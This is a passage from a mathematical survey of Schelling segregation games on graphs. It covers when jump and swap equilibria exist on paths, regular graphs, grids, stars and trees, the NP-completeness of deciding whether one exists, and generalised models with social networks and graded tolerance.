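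Paths and rings have a maximum degree of 2. Agarwal and colleagues proved that they always have an equilibrium by adapting the potential function that Chauhan and colleagues had used for rings. Each edge of the graph gets a value:

- 1 if friends live at its two ends
- 0 if agents of different colours live at its two ends
- 1/3 if at least one end is empty

The potential function is the sum of these values, and every profitable jump raises it. The proof starts with the case where an agent jumps from node *v* to node *w* and both nodes have degree 2.

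While *w* is empty, its two edges are worth 2/3 in total. The agent gains by moving there, so she must have at least one friend next to *w*. After the move, the two edges are worth at least 1, so their total rises by at least 1/3.

The agent cannot have had only friends as neighbours at *v*, because her utility would have been 1 and she would have stayed. Her two edges there were therefore worth at most 1 in total, which is their value if she had one friend and one neighbour of the other colour. After she leaves, they are worth 2/3 in total, so the sum at *v* falls by at most 1/3.

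The gain and the loss cancel only if the agent has one friend and one neighbour of the other colour at each of *v* and *w*. In that case her utility would be 1/2 before and after the jump, so she would have no reason to move. The argument also holds at the end of a path, because arriving there adds 2/3 to the sum and leaving never lowers it. If *v* and *w* are adjacent, the edge between them has an empty end before and after the jump, so its value stays the same.

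Each jump therefore adds at least 1/3 to a sum that cannot exceed the number of edges, *m*, so play must end in an equilibrium after at most 3*m* jumps. Any number strictly between 0 and 1/2 would work in place of 1/3.

The same sum is not a potential function on the eleven-node tree. It is 7 1/3 in the reference placement. The first jump lowers it to 7, because the agent leaves two friends behind on a node of degree 3, and the second jump brings it back to 7 1/3.

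In a swap game no node is empty, so the sum is the number of neighbouring pairs of the same type. Agarwal and colleagues show that on graphs of maximum degree 2, every profitable swap raises this number. Their proofs depend only on the agents who move, so the result still holds if some agents are stubborn or if there are more than two types.

### Swaps on regular graphs

A graph is regular if all its nodes have the same degree. Examples are rings, complete graphs (in which every node is next to every other) and boards whose opposite edges are joined. Chauhan and colleagues proved in 2018 that on regular graphs, swaps between two types always end.

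Suppose a red agent with *r* friends swaps with a blue agent with *b* friends, and they are not neighbours. Their utilities must add up to less than 1, and since both agents have *d* neighbours, *r* + *b* < *d*.

Before the swap, the number of edges at their two nodes that join different colours is (*d* − *r*) + (*d* − *b*). Afterwards the red agent lives among the *b* blue agents who were the blue agent's friends, and the blue agent lives among the *r* red ones, so the number is *r* + *b*. It falls by

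2(*d* − *r* − *b*),

which is at least 2. No other edge in the graph changes. If the two agents are neighbours, the edge between them joins different colours both before and after the swap. The same calculation then applies to the other *d* − 1 edges at each node.

The number of mixed edges starts at *m* or less and falls by at least 2 with each swap, so there can be at most *m*/2 swaps. Echzell and colleagues extended the result to any number of types and showed that there are at most on the order of *m* swaps.

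On a *d*-regular graph, total utility is 2/*d* times the number of matching pairs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a placement with the most matching pairs is an equilibrium and has the highest total utility. Agents who swap until they reach an equilibrium may still end up at one with lower total utility.

### What happens when degrees differ

If two nodes have different degrees, an agent who moves from one to the other can have fewer friends but a larger share of friends among her neighbors. For example, the last placement in the proof for the ten-node tree has three mixed edges. When the red agent at the root swaps with a blue agent on a leaf of *h2*, she goes from two friends to one and the blue agent goes from none to one, so there are still three mixed edges.

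A swap that benefits both agents can even increase the number of mixed edges. In an example from Chauhan and colleagues, an agent with five friends among seven neighbours swaps with an agent of the other colour who has two neighbours and no friends. The first agent's share of friends rises from 5/7 to 1 and the second's from 0 to 2/7, but the number of mixed edges at their two nodes rises from four to five.

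A difference of one is harmless, and a short calculation by Bilò and colleagues shows why. They call a graph almost regular if its largest and smallest degrees differ by one, as on paths and on grids with two rows. Suppose that the agents in a profitable swap are not neighbours, and that they live on nodes of degree *d* and *d* + 1 with *r* and *b* friends. Their shares must satisfy

*r*/*d* + *b*/(*d* + 1) < 1.

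Since *r* and *b* are whole numbers, this implies that *r* + *b* is at most *d*. The number of mixed edges falls by 2*d* + 1 − 2(*r* + *b*), which is at least 1. Bilò and colleagues prove that it also falls by at least 1 when the swapping agents are neighbours, and for any number of types, so agents on an almost regular graph reach an equilibrium after at most *m* swaps.

With degrees *d* and *d* + 2, the number of mixed edges falls by 2*d* + 2 − 2(*r* + *b*). This fall can be zero because *r* + *b* can be as large as *d* + 1. This happens on the ten-node tree, where *d* = 1 and the two agents have two friends in total.

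### Grids

On an ordinary grid, each node is connected to the nodes directly above, below, left and right of it. Corners have degree 2, other border nodes have degree 3, and interior nodes have degree 4. A swap between a corner and an interior node can therefore leave the number of mixed edges unchanged. Bilò and colleagues show that such neutral swaps cannot go on for long.

In a neutral swap, the agent from the interior has three friends among her four neighbours, and she moves to a corner where both neighbours are friends. The corner cannot be part of another neutral swap until the agents next to it have changed. Those agents are on border nodes of degree 3, and every other node's degree is within one of that, so any swap they make lowers the number of mixed edges. Since a grid has four corners, at most four neutral swaps can happen in a row, and play must end.

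The proof depends on no corner being next to an interior node. On the ten-node tree, every leaf is next to a node of the highest degree, so the agent beside a leaf can take part in a neutral swap.

If diagonal neighbours also count, the nodes of a grid have degree 3, 5 or 8. Bilò and colleagues found a cycle of four unrestricted swaps on such a grid, with very small gains for the agents in each swap. In one swap, an agent goes from three friends among five neighbours to five among eight, while her partner goes from three among eight to two among five, and they each gain 1/40. Over the cycle, the number of matching pairs alternately rises and falls by one, and after the fourth swap the colours are back where they started.

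No potential function can exist on these grids, but a game with two types always has an equilibrium. Bilò and colleagues prove this by constructing one. Let ℓ be the length of the grid's shorter side. If the smaller group has at least 2ℓ − 1 agents, they fill the grid from one corner in rows of length ℓ, and the other group takes the rest. Nearly every agent then has a share of at least 3/5. The exceptions are where the two groups meet within a row, and an agent there may have only 1/2 or 2/5. Any two agents from different groups whose shares add up to less than 1 are neighbours there, and neighbours need a sum further below 1 to gain from swapping. If the smaller group has fewer than 2ℓ − 1 agents, they form a roughly triangular block in a corner, with separate patterns for groups of 14 or fewer.

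### Joined stars and caterpillars

Kreisel and colleagues found guarantees of a different kind, for graphs in which degrees can differ greatly. They study graphs made of stars whose centres are joined to one another. In an α-star-constellation graph, every node that is not a leaf has at least α more leaves next to it than non-leaves, where α can be 0 or more. A placement on such a graph is a swap equilibrium exactly when it meets at least one of these conditions:

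- **Matching leaves.** Every agent on a leaf has the same colour as her neighbour.
- **Single contact.** In one of the two colours, at most one agent has any neighbours of the other colour.

If every agent on a leaf has the same colour as the agent at its centre, the agents on leaves have a utility of 1 and do not move. Each agent at a centre has at least as many friends on leaves as other neighbours, so her utility is at least 1/2. If she swapped with an agent of the other colour at another centre, none of the agents on her new leaves would be friends, and her utility would be at most 1/2.

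Suppose that only one red agent has blue neighbours. All other red agents have a utility of 1, and so do all blue agents who are not next to her, so she could only swap with a blue neighbour. That neighbour has no other red neighbours, so the swap would leave the red agent with only blue neighbours and a utility of 0.

If a placement meets neither condition, some agent on a leaf, say a red one, has a blue neighbour and a utility of 0. Another blue agent must also have a red neighbour, since otherwise blue would have a single contact. If this second blue agent swaps with the red agent, it gets a utility of 1 on the leaf, and the red agent gains a friend.

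Some of these graphs have no swap equilibrium. Kreisel and colleagues give an example with three stars, each with three leaves, whose centres form a triangle. Five agents of one colour and seven of the other fill the twelve nodes. Each star has four nodes, and neither five nor seven is a multiple of four, so at least one leaf must differ in colour from its centre. In an equilibrium with such a leaf, the centre would have to be the only agent of its colour adjacent to the other colour. That colour would then need at most four agents or at least nine. To their knowledge, this was the first example of a non-tree graph without a swap equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out an equilibrium with six agents of each colour.

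If the centres instead form a path, the graph is a caterpillar and an equilibrium always exists. Starting at one end of the path, red agents fill each centre and then its leaves until none are left, and blue agents fill the rest. Only the red agent on the last centre they reach can have blue neighbours, so the placement has a single contact. Kreisel and colleagues state this for caterpillars that meet their condition on the number of leaves, but the single-contact argument doesn't depend on that condition, so every caterpillar has a swap equilibrium.

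The same test works on any connected graph, although failing it does not in general rule out an equilibrium. On the ten-node tree, every split of the ten agents except five and five passes the test and so has an equilibrium. For instance, four red agents can fill the root and one whole branch, so that the one at the root is the only red agent with blue neighbours.

### How many deletions an equilibrium survives

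Even on a graph where an equilibrium is guaranteed, a small change to the graph can make an existing equilibrium unstable. Kreisel and colleagues measure how well an equilibrium withstands such changes by deleting edges or nodes. Deleting a node represents a resident leaving the city, since nobody can move into the gap in a swap game. The edge-robustness of an equilibrium is the largest number *r* such that it stays stable after the deletion of any *r* edges. Node-robustness is defined the same way for nodes.

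Deleting an edge can upset an equilibrium only if the edge joins agents of the same colour. Deleting an edge between agents of different colours raises the utility of both and makes neither agent's position more attractive to agents of the other colour.

On a complete graph, every placement is an equilibrium, because all agents are neighbours wherever they are placed. Deleting any number of nodes leaves a smaller complete graph, so the remaining placement is still an equilibrium. But if there are at least two agents of each colour, deleting a single edge between two agents of the same colour makes a swap profitable.

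On a ring with at least three agents of one colour and two of the other, a single deletion can break any equilibrium. On a path, robustness depends on the equilibrium. If each colour forms one block, the placement survives any number of deletions, because there is only one mixed edge and the agents at its ends would lose by swapping. If two red agents are at one end, followed by all the blue agents and then the other red agents, one deletion can break the equilibrium. Once the red agent at the end is gone, her neighbour has a utility of 0 and swaps with the blue agent at the far end of the blue block.

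On an ordinary grid of at least four by four with at least five agents of each colour, two well-chosen deletions can make any equilibrium unstable. If there are equally many agents of each colour and each colour fills half of the columns, the arrangement remains an equilibrium after any single deletion. An agent on the boundary between the halves still has a utility of at least 1/2 after the deletion, and a swap would give her at most 1/3.

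Every swap equilibrium on an α-star-constellation graph, which is made of joined stars, survives the deletion of any α edges. If all the leaves around a centre have the same type as the agent there, she can lose α friends before her utility can drop below 1/2. On a caterpillar, the equilibrium in which only one edge joins agents of different types survives any number of edge deletions.

When deleting an edge breaks an equilibrium, the graph may still have another. For example, deleting an edge from a ring produces a path, where further swaps lead to a new equilibrium. Kreisel and colleagues leave open how many edges can be deleted from a graph before it has no equilibrium.

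### Jumps on graphs of higher degree

Much less is known about jumps once nodes have three or more neighbours. A jump changes the number of agents around the nodes involved, so two agents on a regular graph can have different numbers of neighbouring agents, and the one with more friends does not always have the larger share of friends.

Echzell and colleagues show that jumps can cycle on regular graphs of every degree *d* ≥ 3. In the cycle, an agent whose share of friends is 2/*d* jumps to a node where all her neighbours are friends. This leaves another agent with no neighbours, who then jumps to a node where her share is 1/(*d* − 1). Two more jumps of the same kind restore the original colouring. For *d* = 3, the utilities go from 2/3 to 1 and from 0 to 1/2, as in the four-jump loop on the eleven-node tree. In games with a tolerance threshold, the jumps end if the threshold is at most 2/*d*.

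Echzell and colleagues do not rule out equilibria at placements outside their cycle of jumps, whereas the proof for that tree covers every placement. Their cycle therefore shows only that there is no potential function. It is not known whether every regular graph has a jump equilibrium. Complete graphs always have one, because jumping never changes an agent's neighbours.

An equilibrium is harder to guarantee when there are few empty nodes. If enough empty nodes separate the two colours, and each agent has a friend next to her, everybody has a utility of 1 and nobody moves. On an ordinary grid with at least two agents of each colour, it is enough to have as many empty nodes as there are nodes along the shorter side. Red agents fill the grid from one end and blue agents from the other, with the empty nodes between them. If diagonal neighbours count too, one more empty node is needed. Schelling's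 board of 13 by 16 squares would need only 14 vacant squares, far fewer than it had. An equilibrium therefore exists on his board even for agents who want only neighbours of their own colour, though this does not show that their jumps would lead to it.

The table covers two types of agents and unrestricted moves. "Unknown" means that none of these papers gives a proof or a counterexample for the whole class.

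| Graph | Jump equilibrium | Swap equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Guaranteed | Guaranteed; every placement is one |
| Paths and rings | Guaranteed; jumps always end | Guaranteed; swaps always end |
| Complete graphs | Guaranteed; every placement is one | Guaranteed; every placement is one |
| Other regular graphs of degree 3 or more | Unknown; jumps can cycle | Guaranteed; swaps always end |
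| Almost regular graphs other than paths | Unknown | Guaranteed; swaps always end |
| Ordinary grids with three or more rows and columns | Unknown if few nodes are empty | Guaranteed; swaps always end |
| Grids with diagonal neighbours | Unknown if few nodes are empty | Guaranteed; swaps can cycle |
| Caterpillars | Unknown | Guaranteed |
| Star-constellation graphs | Unknown | Can fail |
| Trees in general | Can fail | Can fail |

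## How hard is it to tell whether a given game has an equilibrium?

A computer can settle the question for a tree with ten or eleven nodes by trying every placement. This soon becomes impractical on larger graphs, because 20 red and 20 blue agents can fill a graph of 40 nodes in about 138 billion colour patterns. Agarwal and colleagues proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete for both jump games and swap games, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast on every graph.

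A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Such a method would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

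To prove that a game has an equilibrium, it is enough to give one. To check a placement in a jump game, we compare each agent's utility with what she would get on each empty node, which takes ten comparisons on the eleven-node tree. In a swap game we check every pair of one red and one blue agent, and the ten-node tree has 25 such pairs. The hard part is finding a placement that passes the check, or showing that none exists.

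### A jump game that settles only on a clique

Agarwal and colleagues start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph *H* has a clique of size *s*, meaning *s* nodes that are all adjacent to one another. They turn *H* and *s* into a jump game that has an equilibrium exactly when *H* has such a clique. A fast test for equilibria would therefore also give a fast test for cliques.

The game has *s* strategic agents, all of them red, and *s* is at least 5. All other agents are stubborn, and their only purpose is to set the utility that each free node offers. The graph has three parts:

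- **The copy.** This is a copy of *H* in which all nodes are free. Each of them is also next to the same *s* − 2 stubborn blue agents.
- **The reserve.** This has *s* − 2 free nodes, each next to 2*s* + 1 stubborn red agents and 2*s* − 1 stubborn blue ones. An agent here always has a utility of 1/2 + 1/(4*s*).
- **The gadget.** This has three free nodes, which offer utilities between 1/3 and 1/2.

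Suppose that *H* has a clique of size *s* and the strategic agents occupy it in the copy. Each of them has *s* − 1 friends and *s* − 2 blue neighbours, so her utility is (*s* − 1)/(2*s* − 3), slightly more than she would get in the reserve. For *s* = 5, these utilities are 4/7 and 11/20. An agent would get at most 1/2 in the gadget and would have at most *s* − 1 friends at any other node in the copy, so nobody moves.

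If *H* has no such clique, the agents cannot all live in the copy with *s* − 1 friends each. Any group of agents in the copy includes someone with at most *s* − 2 friends, and she also has *s* − 2 blue neighbours, so her utility is at most 1/2. She jumps to the reserve if it has a free node. If the reserve is full, at most two agents are in the copy. Each has at most one friend there and a utility of at most 1/4, so she does better on a free node in the gadget. So no agent would live in the copy in an equilibrium. Since the reserve is also better than the gadget, *s* − 2 agents would fill it and the other two would both have to live in the gadget.

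The reduction depends on a difference of one friend. With *s* − 1 friends an agent prefers the copy to the reserve, and with *s* − 2 she prefers the reserve.

### Two agents who never settle

The gadget is a second example of a game with no equilibrium, and it is much easier to check than the eleven-node tree. Its free nodes are *x*, *y* and *z*. Node *x* is adjacent to *y* as well as to its stubborn neighbours, and *z* is adjacent to neither *x* nor *y*.

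| Node | Stubborn neighbours | Utility if the other agent is not next door | Utility if she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 red, 2 blue | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| *y* | 41 red, 80 blue | 41/121 | 42/122 |
| *z* | 5 red, 7 blue | 5/12 | – |

In increasing order, the utilities are 1/3, 41/121, 42/122, 5/12 and 1/2. Two red agents on three nodes leave one node empty, so there are only three cases:

- **If *z* is empty,** the agent on *y* has 42/122 and jumps to *z* for 5/12.
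- **If *y* is empty,** the agent on *x* has 1/3 and jumps to *y* for 41/121. The node she leaves is then empty, so she has no strategic neighbour on *y*.
- **If *x* is empty,** the agent on *z* has 5/12 and jumps to *x* for 1/2, because the other agent is next door on *y*.

Each jump leads to the next case, and the third jump leads back to the first case. In each case the other agent would lose by jumping, so the next move is forced. After three jumps the agents occupy their original two nodes, but with their positions swapped. After six jumps each agent is back where she began.

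The cycle arises because the two agents gain different amounts from being neighbours. An adjacent friend raises the utility of the agent on *x* from 1/3 to 1/2, but adds only about 0.005 for the agent on *y*, who has 121 stubborn neighbours. One agent moves to *x* to be near the other, who then leaves *y* for *z*. As on the eleven-node tree, the agent who leaves harms the friend she leaves behind, whose utility drops back to 1/3. The cycle does not depend on these exact numbers. With 5 red and 9 blue stubborn neighbours, *y* would offer 5/14 without a friend or 6/15 with one, and the order of the five utilities would be the same.

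The gadget needs 136 stubborn agents to control two strategic ones, whereas the eleven-node tree needs none. But the gadget works with strategic agents of a single type, so the problem is NP-complete even under that restriction. Adding edges between stubborn agents connects the three parts of the graph without changing any strategic agent's utility.

For swap games, Agarwal and colleagues use the ten-node tree in place of the gadget. If *H* has no clique of the required size, any equilibrium would have to leave exactly five red and five blue strategic agents on the tree. Every node of the tree also has equal numbers of red and blue stubborn neighbours, which bring all utilities closer to 1/2. A leaf beside a friend is still the best place on the tree and a leaf beside a stranger is still the worst, so the argument for the original tree carries over.

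### Removing the stubborn agents

These reductions left open whether the problem was hard only because some agents were stubborn. Kreisel and colleagues showed that it remains hard without stubborn agents, by converting any suitable game that has them into one where every agent is free to move. They replace each stubborn agent with an ordinary one and attach enough new leaves to her node to hold a large group of friends. With that many friends around her, she has no reason to leave.

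In the swap version, every node that held a stubborn agent becomes the centre of a star. The red centres are all adjacent to one another, and so are the blue centres. Kreisel and colleagues also add many red stars and enough agents of both colours to fill all the new nodes. The nodes where strategic agents lived, which we can call the old free nodes, keep the same neighbours.

The proof starts with a lemma that the problem with stubborn agents is still NP-hard even when every free node has a stubborn neighbour of each colour. The swap reduction of Agarwal and colleagues already produces only instances with this property.

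By the next lemma, an equilibrium of the old game gives an equilibrium of the new one. Let Δ be the largest degree in the old graph. An agent at the centre of a star filled with her friends has a utility above Δ/(Δ + 1). An old free node has at most Δ neighbours, and at least one of them would be a stranger to her, so she would get at most (Δ − 1)/Δ there. If Δ is 10, she has more than 10/11 and could get at most 9/10. A centre occupied by the other colour would be worse still, because its neighbours are friends of its present occupant.

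The converse takes more work to prove because the rules don't force red agents to live in the red stars. Kreisel and colleagues have to show that they live there in every equilibrium. If a star holds both colours, an agent on one of its leaves has a neighbour of the other colour and a utility of 0, and in most cases she can find someone to swap with. A red star occupied entirely by blue agents is harder to rule out, because no agent on its leaves is unhappy.

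An assignment in which blue agents fill a red star is not an equilibrium, because two agents can both gain by swapping. Each red star has exactly one node fewer than there are blue agents, so one blue agent is left outside the star. She has a red neighbour with at most *q* neighbours, where *q* bounds the degree of every node outside the red stars. The blue agent at the centre of the star is next to so many red centres that her utility is below 1/*q*. If she swaps with that red neighbour, she will be next to the blue agent outside the star, so her utility will rise to at least 1/*q*. The red agent's utility will also rise, from at most (*q* − 1)/*q* to at least *q*/(*q* + 1).

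The construction would fail if each red star had one more node. All the blue agents could then fill a single star, where only the agent at the centre would have red neighbours. That placement would be an equilibrium by the single-contact test for swap games.

Given that the red stars hold only red agents, a further lemma shows that the blue stars hold only blue agents. Too few red agents remain to fill a blue star, so any red agent in one would make it mixed, and an agent on one of its leaves could find a partner for a swap. The last lemma shows that removing the new leaves gives an equilibrium of the old game, because everyone who replaced a stubborn agent has the right colour and the old free nodes have the same neighbours as before.

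If the old graph has *N* nodes, the new game's graph can have on the order of *N*⁸ nodes. That size is still polynomial in *N*, which is small enough for a polynomial-time reduction.

### Why jumps are harder to handle

The jump version follows the same plan, but some nodes are always empty. Showing that no blue agent lives in a red star is no longer enough, because the star might also have empty nodes. Many of the swap arguments also rely on a pair of neighbours with different colours. In the jump version, a connected part of the graph can contain both red and blue agents without having such a pair, since empty nodes may separate them.

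Kreisel and colleagues first had to change the reduction from the clique problem. In the original, the free nodes of the copy have only blue stubborn neighbours, but the method requires both colours. They therefore give each of these nodes its own *s* stubborn neighbours, one red and the rest blue. An agent on a clique then has a utility of *s*/(2*s* − 1), still just above the utility available in the reserve, and an agent with one friend fewer again has at most 1/2.

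After a lemma that carries equilibria from the old game to the new one, the proof needs a step that the proof for swaps does not. This step shows that in every equilibrium, each star has an agent at its centre, and each agent on a leaf of a star has a friend at the centre. The stars are large enough that each contains at least three agents, wherever the empty nodes are. If a star's centre were empty, at least two of the agents on its leaves would have the same colour, and either could gain by moving to the centre.

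The lemma about the red stars then has two parts. The first rules out blue agents in these stars and again depends on the stars' size. The second rules out empty nodes, because if a leaf below a red centre were empty, any other red agent with a blue neighbour would want to move there, as on the eleven-node tree. A similar lemma covers the blue stars, which again leaves the original game.

### An algorithm for trees

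Both reductions produce graphs with many cycles. On trees, Agarwal and colleagues use dynamic programming to decide in polynomial time whether an equilibrium exists, provided that the number of types is fixed.

The algorithm picks a root and works up from the leaves. For each node *v*, it considers the branch that consists of *v* and everything below it. Listing every placement on the branch would take too long, so it keeps a table of possible summaries. With two types, a summary contains:

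- the colour of the agent on *v*, or the fact that *v* is empty
- the number of red and blue agents in the branch, and how many of each are on the children of *v*
- for each colour, a lower bound on the utility of the agents on the children of *v*, and another for the agents further down
- for each colour, an upper bound on what an agent from outside the branch could get on an empty node below *v*
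- an upper bound on what the agent on *v* could get there

The table marks a summary as true if some placement on the branch fits it and no agent below *v* wants to jump to an empty node below *v*. These few numbers are enough because an agent's utility depends only on her neighbours. To check whether any red agent wants to jump from one branch to another, the algorithm only has to compare the lowest red utility in the first branch with the highest utility a red agent could get by jumping to the second. The children of *v* have separate bounds because an agent who jumps from a child to an empty *v* leaves a node next to *v* empty, which changes her share of friends at *v*.

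The algorithm adds the branches below a node one at a time and checks every pair of entries from their tables. At the root, it looks for a true summary that contains all the agents and in which no agent has a reason to jump to or from the root.

With *n* agents, there are at most *n*² possible utilities, and each summary contains seven bounds on utility. A table can therefore have up to 3*n*¹⁸ entries. The eleven-node tree would have 33 possible utilities and more than 10¹⁵ entries for every node, although it has only 2,772 colour patterns. The method runs in polynomial time, but trying all the patterns is far quicker on a tree of that size.

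For *k* types, the running time is polynomial in *n*^*k*. The problem is therefore in the parameterised complexity class XP with respect to *k*, meaning that it takes polynomial time for each fixed *k*, but the exponent may grow with *k*. A fixed-parameter algorithm would be better because its running time would be a function of *k* multiplied by a power of *n* that does not depend on *k*. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether one exists.

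The same method works for swap games if the tables leave out empty nodes. Elkind and colleagues also noted in their 2019 paper that a small change lets the method find the equilibrium with the highest total utility.

Star-constellation graphs, like trees, have a fast test. On these graphs, a swap equilibrium must have matching leaves or a single contact. Matching leaves are possible exactly when the sizes of some of the stars add up to the number of red agents. To test for a single contact, we can remove each node in turn and check whether the remaining pieces can be divided between the colours in the right numbers. Both are subset-sum problems, which computers can solve quickly when no size exceeds *n*.

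Checking whether a swap game has an equilibrium is also easier when one colour is rare. A game with *n* nodes and *r* red agents has at most *n*^*r* colour patterns, so trying them all takes polynomial time for any fixed *r*. The problem can therefore be hard only when there are many agents of both colours.

### Later work on parameters

Most later parameterised work addresses related questions. *The Parameterized Complexity of Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (Deligkas, Eiben and Goldsmith, 2022) looks for placements that are good for the agents, whether or not they are stable. It gives a fixed-parameter algorithm when the parameter combines the number of red agents, the number of blue agents and the largest degree. It leaves open whether such an algorithm exists for treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, but conjectures that the problem is W[1]-hard,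 which would be strong evidence against one.

The tree algorithm makes it easy to decide whether an equilibrium exists on a tree, but the problem may be harder on graphs that are nearly trees. One reason for caution comes from graphical games, in which players stay at their nodes and choose strategies, and a player's payoff depends only on her own choice and those of her neighbours. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) finds an error in an earlier algorithm for such games on graphs of small treewidth and proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is W[1]-hard for treewidth, even with two strategies per player. The proof does not carry over directly to Schelling games, where agents choose places.

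Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026), in *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences*, studied agents who care how many neighbours they have but not who those neighbours are. Each swap helps the two agents involved and harms no one, because nobody else's number of neighbours changes. Agents therefore reach a stable placement after at most *n*² swaps. In Schelling games, a swap can harm the friends an agent leaves behind, so this argument fails.

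In that model, it is still hard to decide whether a stable placement exists when agents jump. Deligkas and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if each agent accepts some numbers of neighbours and rejects the rest, and that even two agents on a path may have no stable placement. For example, if one agent wants a neighbour and the other wants to be alone, the first can chase the second along a path of four nodes for ever.

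### What the hardness results rule out

The known sufficient conditions for an equilibrium, such as equal degrees in a swap game, are easy to check but do not cover every game that has one. The hardness results imply that, unless P = NP, no efficiently checkable condition exactly separates the games with an equilibrium from those without, because checking it would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Researchers can keep finding graph classes that guarantee or rule out an equilibrium, but any efficient test based on them will leave some games undecided.

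There is a similar limit on proofs that no equilibrium exists. If every game without an equilibrium had a proof of this that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has such a proof. Most computer scientists doubt that too. The proofs for the ten-node and eleven-node trees are short because many placements on them look alike, and we cannot expect this of other graphs.

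Changing what agents want does not necessarily make the problem easier. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also hard when agents seek neighbours of other types, and *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* (2023) contains hardness results for agents who prefer a certain mix of types.

All these results concern the worst case, and the graphs in the reductions are not much like street maps. The construction without stubborn agents contains large cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all adjacent to one another, and its degrees grow with the size of the game. It therefore does not settle how hard the problem is on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, or on graphs with a fixed maximum degree. A hardness proof for those graphs would probably have to start from a problem other than finding cliques, which is easy on both.

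## Which more general models inherit the non-existence?

Any model that contains the classical two-type game as a special case also contains the games on the ten-node and eleven-node trees, so it cannot guarantee an equilibrium on every graph. Several later models therefore need no new proof of non-existence. However, a small change in the definitions, such as the utility of an agent with no neighbours, can exclude the classical game from a model, and then this argument does not apply.

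### When a counterexample carries over

A model contains the classical game if some choice of its parameters gives the same placements and the same profitable moves, even if the utilities differ. For instance, the same moves are profitable if each agent instead minimizes one minus her classical utility. A model that contains the classical game inherits its NP-hardness as well as its instances without equilibria. Existence guarantees carry over from the larger model to the classical game, so a proof that every game in the larger model has an equilibrium on stars also covers the classical game on stars.

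The rule does not cover the rest of the larger model. A model with an adjustable parameter could lack equilibria at the classical setting and have them at every other setting, so determining whether equilibria exist at those other settings requires a separate proof.

A model that keeps the existing moves and adds others inherits the non-existence. Every placement on the eleven-node tree has a profitable jump, so there would still be no equilibrium if agents could also swap. Removing moves can create an equilibrium. For example, the ten-node tree has one when agents can swap only with direct neighbours.

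The two tree counterexamples do not carry over to a model that replaces the utility altogether. In Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026), *Stability in Distance Preservation Games on Graphs*, each agent has an ideal distance from some of the others, and her cost is the sum of the differences between the ideal and actual distances. No choice of ideal distances turns this cost into a share of friends, so Deligkas and colleagues needed their own counterexamples. They found some on paths, with two agents for jumps and three for swaps. On a path of four nodes, two jumping agents never settle if one wants them to be one step apart and the other wants two.

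Existence also needed a separate proof here. If both agents in every pair want the same distance, stable placements always exist for both jumps and swaps. A pair's mismatch then counts equally against both agents, so each profitable move lowers the sum of all mismatches. Friendship in the classical game is mutual too, but two neighbouring friends can value each other differently, because a friend adds 1 to the utility of an agent on a leaf and only 1/3 to that of an agent with three neighbours.

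### Friends given by a social network

Agarwal and colleagues generalised types by using an arbitrary undirected social network to specify which agents are friends. The utility is otherwise unchanged, and an agent without neighbours still gets 0. If the social network consists of separate cliques, one for each type, this is the classical game. Two separate cliques of five agents therefore give the games on both trees, so equilibria can also fail to exist in social-network games, for both jumps and swaps.

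In a social network, a friend's friend may be a stranger. Two agents of the same type never both gain by swapping in the classical game, but two friends in a social network may both gain because they can have different friends. Agarwal and colleagues had to allow for such swaps when they extended the guarantee for stars. The agent at the centre of a star could gain only by swapping with a friend, who would then be her only neighbour. That friend already has a utility of 1 on her leaf, so she would refuse the swap.

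The guarantee for paths and rings also carries over, because its potential function depends only on which neighbours are friends, not on why they are friends.

Finding the best placement, however, becomes harder with a social network. With two types on a full ring, one block of each colour gives the highest total utility. With a social network, Agarwal and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any placement reaches a given total utility, even on a ring. Their reduction turns each node of a graph *H* into an agent and makes two agents friends if their nodes are adjacent. All agents can have utility 1 on the ring exactly when *H* has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every node once. An equilibrium of the same game is easy to find, since every sequence of profitable moves on a ring ends.

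### Ordered types and graded tolerance

In the classical game, agents treat all neighbours of other types alike. Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2023), in *Not all strangers are the same*, order the types, as one might order voters by their parties' positions, and let tolerance decline with distance in that order. An agent counts a neighbour of her own type as 1, a neighbour one type away as *t*₁, a neighbour two types away as *t*₂, and so on. These values never increase with distance, and the last is below 1. Her utility is the average of the values over her neighbours, or 0 if she has none. Every type has the same number of agents.

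Setting *t*₁ and all later numbers to 0 gives the classical jump game. The eleven-node tree has five agents of each colour, as the model requires, and the convention for isolated agents is the same. The rule therefore applies, but only at zero tolerance.

For two types, a short calculation covers positive tolerance as well. If *u* is an agent's classical utility and she has at least one neighbour, her new utility is

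*t*₁ + (1 − *t*₁)*u*.

This rises with *u*, so agents who have neighbours rank their options exactly as before. The only change is that isolation, previously as bad as having only neighbours of the other type, is now worse. Kanellopoulos and colleagues conclude that every equilibrium of the tolerant game is also an equilibrium of the classical game, and that the only classical equilibria to disappear are ones with isolated agents. The eleven-node tree has no equilibrium in the classical game, so it has none in the tolerant game at any *t*₁ below 1.

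Tolerance can even remove a game's only equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues describe a tree whose centre is joined to two hubs with three leaves each and to a node *w*, which has a single leaf *z*. Five red and five blue agents live on it, and the classical game has one equilibrium up to symmetry. Red agents occupy the centre, one hub and that hub's leaves, blue agents occupy the other hub, its leaves and *z*, and *w* is empty. The blue agent on *z* is isolated. If she moved to *w*, her only neighbour would be the red agent at the centre. This would not improve her utility in the classical game, but it would for any positive *t*₁, so she jumps. Every equilibrium of a tolerant game is also an equilibrium of the classical game, so this game has none for any *t*₁ strictly between 0 and 1.

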